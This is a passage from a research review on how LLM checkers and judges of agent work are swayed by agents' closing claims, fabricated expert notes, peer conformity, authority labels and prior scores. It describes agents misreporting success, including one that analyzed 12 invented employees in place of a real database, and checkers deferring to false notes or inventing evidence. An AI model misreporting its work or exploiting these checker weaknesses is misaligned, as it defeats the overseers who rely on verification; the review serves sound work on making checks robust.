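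The distinction between style and content is less clear. In the study's example, the confident version calls the agent's step correct, but the original does not. Some of the 5 to 10 points may therefore come from a mild claim of correctness rather than from tone.

The study reports the effect of rewriting only for failed runs. Without the same rewrites of successful runs, readers can't tell whether the judges became more lenient in general or got worse at telling success from failure.

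Some of the labels may also be wrong. For 500 of the 800 runs, GPT-5 decided whether the agent had succeeded. In a check on 50 tasks, GPT-5 agreed perfectly with a human annotator. However, the study's scores for two other models on these tasks are only possible if the annotator found two or four successes among the 50, so the check provides very little evidence about whether GPT-5 recognizes success. Wrong labels would not change the finding that rewriting altered the verdicts, but they could mean that some of the "false" accepts were correct. They may also make GPT-5 mini look more accurate than it is, because it had one of the lowest false-accept rates and may share some of GPT-5's mistakes.

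Finally, the rewriting model had instructions to mislead and could do so throughout the run, so the results measure how these judges respond to a thoroughly dishonest account. An ordinary agent that makes one mistaken claim at the end exposes the judge to fewer misleading statements.

### Real closing messages and newer judges

Li tested that milder case in September 2026, using patches that 21 agents wrote for 100 software issues. The benchmark's tests determined whether each patch resolved its issue. Each judge saw every patch three times in random order: once alone, once with the agent's own closing message, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The last message served as a placebo, since it had the agent's style but no relevant content.

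The judges were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the more recent GPT-6 Sol. Li had predicted that the agent's own message would raise the false-accept rate, but it did not.

| Judge | Change in false accepts with the agent's own message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

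Each row is based on about 820 failed patches. An average effect as large as the 20 to 30 points in *Gaming the Judge* is far outside all three intervals. The placebo changed the false-accept rate by less than one point, and the agent's own message changed the share of good patches that passed by less than half a point. Claude Opus 5.5 was also due to be included, but its provider stopped returning verdicts, and the partial results are too uncertain to add much.

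The age of the models cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because GPT-5 mini was a judge in both and was already one of the more resistant ones in *Gaming the Judge*. The judges in Li's study were also not good at spotting failures. In the main experiment, where they saw only the patches, the typical false-accept rate was about 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini and 40% for GPT-6 Sol, so they often accepted bad work even without a false claim.

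The differences between the two experiments suggest other reasons. Li used whatever the agents had written, without selecting confident or false messages, and showed the judges one message per patch instead of misleading reasoning throughout a run. Submitting a patch already implies that the agent thinks it works. If nearly every agent then says so, the message is about as likely to accompany a broken patch as a working one, and a judge should ignore it. Li's judges could also see the complete patch, whereas a judge of a web task has to reconstruct what happened from clicks and screenshots, so the agent's account can have more influence.

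The result applies to this set-up, and Li does not claim that it extends to full traces. It is still strong evidence against the idea that any closing message from an agent will noticeably bias any checker.

### When the claim comes with reasoning

An agent may also give reasons for believing its work is correct. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that correctly answered only 116 of 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

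The table below gives the results for that set. Each cell shows the figure without the reasoning, then an arrow, then the figure with it. The rates, d′ and c are derived from the published shares.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
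| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.6 |

The small judge became much more lenient when it saw the reasoning, while Claude and DeepSeek became much stricter. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. But d′ did not improve for any of these judges. Claude rejected far more answers, both correct and wrong, which helps accuracy when more than three-quarters of the answers are wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Claude again rejected more correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 78%.

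Claude may have been suspicious because the reasoning came from a weak model and was visibly uncertain. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, reading the reasoning made all the judges more likely to pass wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into otherwise fluent reasoning, which made nearly all judges more likely to fail the answer. False facts had a larger effect. The judges therefore responded to both what the reasoning said and how smoothly it read, so a capable agent's mistaken argument would benefit from being fluent.

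### What persuades a model that has its own answer

Another group of experiments from 2026 tests conformity, the tendency of a model to give up its own answer when other models disagree. This is only partly like checking. The model answers a question itself, usually a multiple-choice one, and has no finished work to inspect. Its peers give opinions about the question, whereas an agent reports on something it did. The closest situation in checking is a checker that has formed a view and then reads other reviewers' verdicts. These experiments can help explain which features of a claim persuade a model, but they can't be used to estimate how often a checker would pass bad work.

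Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave 2,500 questions to four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). Each model answered, read one-line answers from six simulated peers, then answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, a rise of 47 points. When all six gave the correct answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, a rise of 19 points.

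The claim in the paper's title rests on these figures, but the comparison is uneven because the baseline already favours the correct answer, which has three votes to one for each wrong answer. Six correct peers add to that lead, whereas six wrong peers remove it and give every vote to the same wrong answer. The final rates are much closer, at 63% misled and 52% corrected. Some of that gap is probably due to difficulty, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, since the questions a model first got wrong tend to be harder.

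The average also combines models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96% of its correct answers when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18%. Mistral-7B showed the opposite asymmetry, with correct peers raising its rate of corrections by 16 points and wrong peers raising its rate of new errors by 10.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found much less conformity in a wider test. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the 12 open models tested adopted it in 13.3% of trials on average, or 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. One small Llama model reached 41%, but none of the others exceeded 17%. Wrong peers clearly can mislead models, but the rate varies so much with the model and the prompt that neither 63% nor 13% is a useful general figure.

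### Authority, track record and identity

Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles such as "team leader". In the baseline condition, one such title raised the share of correct answers abandoned by models to 20.6%, from 15.6% without it. When all six peers already agreed on a wrong answer, a title increased that share by only two percentage points.

The reported effect was larger when the number of labelled peers rose from one to five. Models switched to the labelled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was correct and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But all the labelled peers gave one answer and all the unlabelled peers gave the opposite one, so adding labelled peers also turned a minority of one into a majority of five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the majority. It does show that the two together swayed models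 almost equally whether the answer was right or wrong.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a peer's status and reliability separately. They showed a model its own earlier answer and a peer's argument for a different one. They described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They then measured the odds the model gave to the peer's answer relative to its own. These are the results for their three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

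| Change in the description of the peer | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | odds × 1.1 | odds × 1.0 | odds × 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | odds × 1.8 | odds × 2.4 | odds × 6.7 |

A professor with a poor record persuaded all three models less than a peer with no description. This is reasonable, because a record on similar questions is better evidence than a title. However, the professor's record was only a claim in the prompt, so a false claim about an agent's past reliability might sway these models more than an impressive title.

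Even arbitrary group labels can affect how much a model conforms to its peers. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, conformity to a unanimous wrong majority rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the peers belonged to the model's own randomly named color group, and fell to 4.2% when they belonged to the other group. Labels naming the peers' model family had a similar but weaker effect, and the increase for a model's own family was not statistically significant. A checker that knows which model did the work might show a similar bias, though the experiment did not involve checking.

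Batra and colleagues also tested the effect of authorship by swapping the labels on two responses, so that the model read a peer's response, unchanged, as its own previous opinion. This multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, while moving the response to another position in the prompt made almost no difference. If checkers behave similarly, a checker may give an agent's account more weight when it appears in the checker's own earlier turns than when it comes from someone else.

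### Does the answer persuade, or the argument?

Batra and colleagues tested which part of a peer's message influences a model by splitting real messages in two. The model saw either only the peer's final answer or only the reasoning, without the line that stated the answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds in favour of the peer's position by 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by 3.7. On their measure, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. The separation is imperfect because reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious even without a final line.

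This fits the results from web tasks, where false statements about progress misled judges more than a confident tone did. It also suggests why a short closing message might have little effect in Li's experiment. The message may contain the claim that the patch works but little argument for it.

Batra and colleagues then examined when models change their answers. They interrupted models that were about to change their answers and forced them to respond after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. In Qwen, 65% of these forced responses already gave the changed answer, compared with 22% when models changed their answers after the same number of turns without seeing any peers. The gap was smaller in Llama (52% and 35%) and large in Gemma (49% and 13%). Neutral filler of equal length, tested only on Qwen, made little difference, so having more text to process does not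 explain the gap.

In many cases, the reasoning a model writes after reading a peer's response supports a decision it would have made without that reasoning. A checker's written explanation may have the same weakness. The agent's claim may have influenced the verdict even if the explanation never mentions it, and the only reliable way to find out is to run the check again without the claim.

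## Do tools protect a checker from a false claim?

Most of the checkers described so far could only read. In the hotel booking, a checker with tools could have opened the booking page and looked at the date instead of relying on the agent's account.

Tools make checkers more accurate when nobody has planted a false claim. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 516 agent runs on web research, files, databases and office software. With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.64 to 0.77. The gain varied widely by task, and GPT-5 mini improved by 0.31 on presentation slides but by less than 0.02 on databases. Even with tools, GPT-5 mini scored below Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that reached 0.75 without them.

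### Four checkers and a false note

Brown and colleagues tested whether a false note misleads a checker that has tools. They used about 980 finished runs from five datasets. Three are from AJ-Bench and cover databases, files and web research. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported bugs in real software projects.

The checkers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each checker received the agent's full trace and was told to investigate before deciding. Depending on the task, it could run code, query the database, open files, or search the web and fetch pages.

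The note was one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. It said that a domain expert had "determined with confidence" either that some requirements were unmet or that all were met. It always contradicted the majority verdict that the checker had reached in three checks without the note, so it was true only when that verdict was wrong.

The table shows how many correct verdicts the false note overturned.

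| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29 of 61 (48%) | 15 of 57 (26%) | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 46 (48%) |
| Files | 43 of 107 (40%) | 10 of 97 (10%) | 43 of 76 (57%) | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Web research | 41 of 113 (36%) | 30 of 110 (27%) | 15 of 107 (14%) | 7 of 109 (6%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 28 of 71 (39%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 13 of 93 (14%) |
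| SWE-bench | 146 of 395 (37%) | 10 of 393 (3%) | 47 of 392 (12%) | 129 of 357 (36%) |
| All | 287 of 747 (38%) | 78 of 731 (11%) | 169 of 707 (24%) | 196 of 691 (28%) |

According to the paper's abstract, the note overturned "up to 40%" of correct verdicts. That is close to Opus 4.7's overall rate, but four of the twenty combinations of checker and dataset had higher rates. The highest, 77%, comes from only 47 verdicts, so the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%.

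Without the note, the four checkers were about equally accurate (71% to 76%), and Opus 4.7 was the best. If the note appeared only where it was false, Opus 4.7 would become the worst, at 47%, and Sonnet 4.6 the best, at 67%. A developer who chose a checker by its accuracy without the note would have picked the one that false notes misled most.

Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench because it had done the work in those runs, and Brown and colleagues suggest that it may have favored its own work. But on the three AJ-Bench datasets, where the runs came from a variety of models, it also lost a smaller share of its correct verdicts than Opus 4.7 did (21% versus 40%).

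Brown and colleagues also suggest that a note has less influence when the checker can settle the question by running tests, as on SWE-bench. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B fit this explanation, but the other two checkers each lost more than a third of their correct verdicts on SWE-bench. Brown and colleagues did not measure how easy each dataset was to verify.

The experiment shows that tools don't make a checker immune to a false note, but not how much they protect it, because every checker had tools. Without them, the effect of a note might have been twice as large as the rates in the table suggest. Measuring the protection would require giving the same checkers the same runs and notes without tools.

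### One migration, step by step

The database example from the first section shows how a checker can find the right answer and still give the wrong one. The agent had to add 200 customer records to an existing table in bulk, leave the fax field empty, and assign every customer to the same support employee.

Without a note, the checker counted the new rows and found 200. It confirmed that their ID numbers ran from 60 to 259, looked at the fax and support fields, and compared some records with the original data. Everything was correct, and it passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

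The note in this example was blunter than the standard one. It said that an expert had independently verified that the agent "DEFINITELY did NOT succeed". The checker made the same queries, got the same results and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then tried to reconcile this with the expert's claim, made three more queries and again found every requirement satisfied. Its final explanation was that the evidence strongly indicated success but that it would defer to the expert. It marked the run as failed with a confidence of 0.70 and listed the expert's statement among its evidence.

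The note lowered the checker's stated probability of success from 0.99 to 0.30, since a confidence of 0.70 in failure leaves 0.30 for success. The odds of success fell from 99:1 to 3:7, a factor of 231. By Bayes' rule, an expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify that drop, assuming the expert is equally reliable on good and bad runs and makes mistakes independently of the checker.

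Models' stated confidences are only rough, so 0.99 may have been too high. Even if 0.90 was a fairer starting point, the expert would still have to be right about 95% of the time. The checker had no information about the expert's record, and it found nothing in the database to support the expert's claim.

### Which notes had the most influence?

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a different task. It read failed runs from the file, database and SWE-bench datasets and marked which of seven or nine types of fault each run contained. The note listed all the types. The score was the share of types unmarked without the note that the checker marked with it. A checker that marked two of seven types without the note and five with it would score 60%, because it added three of the remaining five.

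| Feature varied | Version of the note | Remaining faults added |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or request | States that the faults are present | 65% |
| | Tells the checker to treat the run as having them | 46% |
| | Asks the checker to verify them | 22–24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
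| Certainty | "definitely" | 62% |
| | "likely" | 41% |
| | "appearing to" | 35% |
| | "possibly" | 22% |
| Position | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the trace | 66% |
| | One line in the agent's voice | 43% |
| | Five such lines | 34% |
| | Twenty-five such lines | 42% |

A note asserting that the faults existed influenced the checker two to three times as much as a note asking it to look for them. How certain the note sounded made a similar difference. A line in the agent's voice had a weaker effect, which did not grow when the experimenters repeated the line throughout the trace.

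Small differences in the table may come from wording. A note from a domain expert scored 65% in one comparison and 80% in another that worded it differently. The gap between a reviewer and an unnamed source is smaller than those 15 points, so their order is uncertain. The gap between an expert and an earlier language-model judge is much larger, although those two notes also used slightly different verbs.

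The scores measure influence rather than error, because no answer key recorded which faults were real. All the runs had failed, so some of the faults were real, and some of the checker's additions may have been correct when the note asked it to verify the faults.

Experiments without tools support the finding about sources. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with a false statement about how others had answered. On questions about a short passage, the models answered wrongly 37% of the time when told that nine experts had chosen the wrong answer, 16% when told that nine language models had, and 10–12% with no such statement. When told that one expert and one language model disagreed, models that changed their answer switched to the expert's in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. The models that Shapira and colleagues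 tested also followed a source more often when the prompt gave that source a better record of past accuracy.

Even a much weaker note can change a pass-or-fail verdict. Brown and colleagues gave all four checkers a remark that began "I only skimmed this quickly" and said that the agent "might not have fully completed the task". The remark overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across checkers and datasets, compared with 31% for the confident expert. Pooling all the runs instead gives rates of 8% and 26%.

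Some of that 11% may be chance. If a checker with no note passes a run two times in three, the majority in a new set of three checks would still fail it 26% of the time. Most runs are probably less evenly split, but the experiment has no second set of checks without a note to measure how often the majority changes by chance. Chance can't explain the much larger effect of the expert's note.

### False reports of failure and success

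An agent that misreports its work usually claims success, so the next table separates the two kinds of false note. The first column shows how often a false report of failure made checkers fail good work that they had correctly passed. The second shows how often a false report of success made them pass bad work that they had correctly failed.

| Dataset | False report of failure | False report of success |
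|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench | 21% | 36% |

False reports of failure did more harm than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. With SWE-bench excluded, they did more harm for every checker, and false reports of success overturned 24% of correct verdicts for Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 10% for GPT-OSS-120B.

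The exception is less certain than the other results. The published rates imply that fewer than one in ten correct verdicts on SWE-bench were fails, so the 36% comes from few cases. Brown and colleagues think the checkers may have seen some of these widely used problems in training. They also note that the agents' traces often contain passing tests, which may support a false report of success.

The general pattern may arise because a false claim of failure is harder to refute than a false claim of success, though the experiment did not test this explanation. A run succeeds only if it meets every requirement, so a checker can refute the claim that the work is complete by finding one clear fault. To refute the claim that some unnamed requirement is unmet, the checker has to examine every requirement and be sure that it has understood each one.

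An agent's own false claim differs from the expert's note in that it reports success, appears in the trace and comes from a language model. Each of these features was associated with a weaker effect in at least one part of the study, which is another reason to think the main flip rates overstate how often a plain claim by an agent would mislead these checkers. We can't just multiply the reductions, because Brown and colleagues measured the effects of position and source on the fault-marking task and the effect of direction on pass-or-fail verdicts. Even the line in the agent's voice repeated an expert's finding of faults instead of claiming success. An agent can also do more than add one false line, such as inventing progress at every step.

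### Three ways of reaching the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types. In over-trust, the checker investigates about as well as before and reaches the right conclusion, but then defers to the note, as it did with the migration. In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement to justify the new verdict. In under-investigation, it stops searching once it finds something that agrees with the note.

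In one case, an agent had sorted nine files into three folders by size, and the checker confirmed that all nine were in the right place. After reading that an expert had found the run unsuccessful, the checker invented a reason for the failure. It argued that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test would look somewhere else. But a command the checker had run showed that the agent had worked in the folder the checker was asked to judge.

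In one case, the checker stopped investigating early when it was given a false note that the work was complete. The agent had to analyze a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it made a table of 12 invented employees and analyzed that instead. Without the note, the checker made 30 tool calls. It counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With the note, it made 11 tool calls and saw the names of the real tables but never queried them. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created the data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

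A panel of three language models assigned the types after reading the checker's records with and without the note. It classified 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's as over-trust. Stopping early accounted for 11% of the two Claude models' flips, compared with 23% across all four checkers. The open-weight models' flips were spread more evenly across the three types.

These shares cover changes in both pass-or-fail verdicts and ratings of completeness, reasoning and other qualities, some of which have no objective answer. For pass-or-fail verdicts alone, the panel found over-trust in 46% of the flips and invention in 33%, across all four checkers.

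Three people independently sorted 97 of the pass-or-fail flips. All three agreed on 76% of them, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% stopping early and 9% invention. The panel matched the majority label in 74% of cases. It reported invention 26 times, compared with 9 for the people. DeepSeek-R1, one of the panel's members, did no better than guessing, and Opus 4.7 by itself agreed with the people slightly more often than the panel did.

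The paper reports that the panel recognized 53 of 59 cases of over-trust. The total should probably be 71 rather than 59, since 73% of 97 is 71 and only 71 fits the paper's other counts. The panel therefore seems to have missed about a quarter of these cases instead of a tenth. This makes its labels less reliable but strengthens the main finding, because the people found more over-trust than the panel did.

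Some cases of over-trust are less clear than the migration. In one web research task, the agent had to identify five instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a huqin, while the museum's title for it is "Erhu", which is a type of huqin. The checker accepted the answer in two of three attempts without a note, but rejected it all three times when given a note that the work was incomplete. According to Shi and colleagues, people labelled the answers in this dataset, and a reasonable person might have rejected this one too.

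The types also depend on what the checkers wrote. The checker in the migration said it was deferring, but in other cases the written reasons may not be what caused the change, as the experiments on peer influence suggested.

### Does more investigation make the problem worse?

Brown and colleagues found that the two Claude models were more likely to give up a correct verdict in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6. Brown and colleagues say that the harder the Claude models investigate, the more the note sways them. The correlations were negative for the open-weight models, at −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B.

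The correlations are weak, and they don't show that investigating longer caused the flips. The checkers chose how many turns to take, and they probably took more on difficult runs, where the evidence was less clear and they could reasonably give a note more weight. The note can also cause the extra work. In the migration, the checker made more queries because its findings contradicted the expert. The length of the agent's run may matter too. A longer trace gives the checker more to examine, and Shi and colleagues observe that failed runs in office software are typically longer than successful ones.

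Shi and colleagues set the turn limit themselves and found that a higher limit improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 score on every type of task they tested. Their checker wasn't given a false note, so the result doesn't show whether a higher limit also helps with contaminated prompts. An experimenter could test this by assigning turn limits at random, with and without the note. Without such a test, the correlation doesn't justify making a checker investigate less.

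### Was it a mistake to defer?

The checkers had some reason to trust an expert. Without a note, their verdicts were right about three times in four. If a checker has no other information about the case and disagrees with the expert from the earlier calculation, who is right nine times in ten, the odds that its own verdict is right drop from 3:1 to 1:3, so it should follow the expert.

The expert in the experiment was wrong 71% to 76% of the time, because the note contradicted every verdict and most verdicts were right. Brown and colleagues did not ask the checkers how reliable they thought the expert was. Those estimates would have allowed a comparison with Bayes' rule like the one Atwell and colleagues make.

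Deference is harder to defend when the checker already has decisive evidence, as it did in the migration. All four checkers followed the note more often when it was true, so they may have partly taken the strength of their evidence into account.

| Checker | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% |
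| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% |

The evidence the checkers gathered may have helped them resist the false notes. They may also have been less sure of their wrong verdicts to begin with, so that any contradiction would have changed more of those verdicts.

Some of the corrections came from better checking. In one run, the agent claimed the film *Fanny and Alexander* was on a list of the director Ari Aster's favorites. The website blocked the checker from opening the list. Without a note, the checker assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list, and failed the run for that reason. The panel attributed about a third of the corrections to better checking. In 29% of the corrections, the checker simply adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

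It may be hard to remove harmful deference and keep the useful kind. Shapira and colleagues searched two small open models for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that support deference to a user's false belief. After they set 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of billions, the models deferred less to users and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they selected were the same. Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off with prompts. The warnings that prevented the most harmful flips also prevented many of the helpful ones.

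## Do earlier scores and reviews in the prompt shift the next verdict?

Brown and colleagues made up their expert's note for an experiment, but an ordinary checking system can put an earlier verdict in the prompt without anyone meaning to influence the checker.

### How old verdicts get into the prompt

Suppose the migration agent copies only 150 of the 200 rows. A checker scores the work 2.5 out of 5 and sends it back, and the agent copies the missing rows. If the system records earlier attempts in the prompt, the prompt for the next check will include the line "Prior score: 2.5", which describes the database before the repair.

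In a pipeline, a cheap model may label every item before a stronger model reviews the labels, so the reviewer's prompt contains the first label along with the item. A checker's prompt can also contain its own earlier verdicts. Developers often send many items through one conversation to save money, so by the eleventh item the prompt includes the checker's previous ten answers. Earlier verdicts also build up when one model checks a piece of work, repairs it and then checks the next piece in the same conversation.

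The weight an earlier verdict deserves depends on what was judged. A verdict on the same item is evidence, and its value depends on the accuracy of the model that produced it. A verdict on an earlier draft is weaker evidence because the agent has since changed the work. Verdicts on other items are evidence only of how common faults are in the batch.

### A failing score from the previous round

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of scores left over from a revision loop. They used 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 was instructed to write one competent but not exceptional answer to each task. Eight judges from 2024 and 2025 scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

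Each judge saw every answer, unchanged, with three different prompts. One had no history, and another included only the fact that the answer was a revision. The third also included an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. The prior score was always failing because passing answers don't go back for revision.

The table compares the prompt that included a prior score with the prompt that had no history. The intervals show how much the average shift depends on which texts were in the test.

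| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −6 points |
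| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when the prompt included a failing score, though the shift was tiny for two of them. Larger judges were not consistently less affected. Among the Llama models, the smallest shifted most, but the middle one shifted least.

How much the pass rate falls depends on how close a judge's scores are to the pass mark. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's, but its pass rate fell only 3 points, compared with 9 for Qwen. We can't count the lost passes as errors, because the 20 answers had no labels showing which deserved to pass. In a real revision loop, though, each extra failure would send the answer back for another round and add another failing score to the record.

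Scores fell much less in code review than in the other three categories, by an average of 0.05 compared with 0.28 to 0.34. The code review result comes from five pieces of code, and the effect varied between judges.

Two limits of the experiment make it less certain that the effect is anchoring. All the prior scores were low, so the results would be the same whether the judge was pulled towards the number or became stricter towards any work with a history of failure. Besides the prior score, the prompt also gave an attempt count and called the answer a revision. On one creative writing text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only mentioned a revision, and to 4.36 when it included a prior score. The mention of a revision could therefore account for almost a third of the drop on that text.

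### Does it matter what the old score was?

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same creative writing text to test whether a lower prior score has a larger effect. They looked at the probability that GPT-4.1, the judge, assigned to each digit when writing its score. Without a history, the digit 5 had a probability of 93% and the digit 4 had 7%. With a prior score, the digit 4 had a probability of nearly 100%, whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

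They call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of a prior score matters more than its value. It appeared partly in Llama-3.2-3B. The two larger Llama models barely changed their scores on the test texts, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

The evidence from GPT-4.1 is weaker than it looks. The average score of 4.36 implies that the judge gave decimal scores, but the published probabilities cover only the first digit. When that digit is almost certain to be 4, the probabilities can't show whether the score moves between 4.1 and 4.7. Kapetanovic and colleagues also chose this text because it showed a strong effect.

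Another of their tests, on a summarization text, gave a different result. GPT-4.1's score rose by an average of 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score. If the relationship is linear, its score would be about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9. Without a history, it averaged 4.2. A prior score just below the pass mark therefore had almost no effect on this text's score, but a very low one was enough to make the text fail.

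The value of the number in the prompt also mattered in Valencia-Clavijo's variants of the wheel test, which asked questions such as what percentage of Asian countries belong to the UN. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every whole-number answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to compute a weighted average answer. Across the six models, changing the number in the prompt from 10 to 65 raised this average by a median of 7 points. The average also tended to be higher with the larger number in other pairs 55 points apart.

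This method can detect a shift even if the most likely answer stays the same. An old score might likewise bring a checker closer to changing its verdict without changing it. Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the number contributed to the probabilities by leaving out parts of the prompt in every combination. These contributions often didn't match the shifts in the answers, so they don't explain how the number had its effect. The models were answering general-knowledge questions, not judging work, and the study had no version without a number to show the effect of merely including one.

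Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) included prior scores in a later test, reported in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, which return a score or a choice directly instead of writing text. The models rated the humor of edited headlines, the helpfulness of responses and the relevance of summaries, with 1,500 items for each task. The prompt included a statement that an automated judge had given the item either the highest or the lowest possible rating.

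All three models gave higher ratings after the high score than after the low one on every task. The gap ranged from 0.8% of the scale, for Clef Flash on summaries, to 19.1%, for Perplexity Decider on humor, which would be 0.04 to 0.95 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Agrawal and Mamidi also tested a prompt that mentioned feedback without specifying it, and they attribute the main shifts to the direction of the feedback, not to the extra text. Perplexity Decider gave exactly the same ratings when they repeated a request, so a judge with consistent ratings can still be influenced by an earlier score.

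These results make it unlikely that earlier scores only make judges stricter. But the published gaps compare high earlier scores with low ones, so they don't show how much a high score alone would inflate a rating. Ratings of humor and helpfulness also leave more room for opinion than a check of whether 200 rows have arrived.

### A wrong label from an earlier stage

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested the effect of passing labels down a pipeline, using 441 samples from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The company's original classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, was right on 219 samples and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then judged the samples again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

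For the 222 errors, the earlier label was the classifier's own wrong answer. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it didn't see the label and 25 when it did, which is the 48% drop in corrections reported in the paper's abstract. Telling GPT-4.1 only that it was looking at a revision did not reduce corrections.

The experimenters took the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, chose one of the two wrong labels at random for each, and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly without a label, and it switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

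In this task, GPT-4.1 seems to have followed the old verdict's label rather than just become less accurate. The published percentages imply that it chose the wrong label supplied in the prompt for 16 more samples overall, while its count for the other wrong label went from 27 to 28. If the extra text had merely confused the model, the other wrong label should have gained more too.

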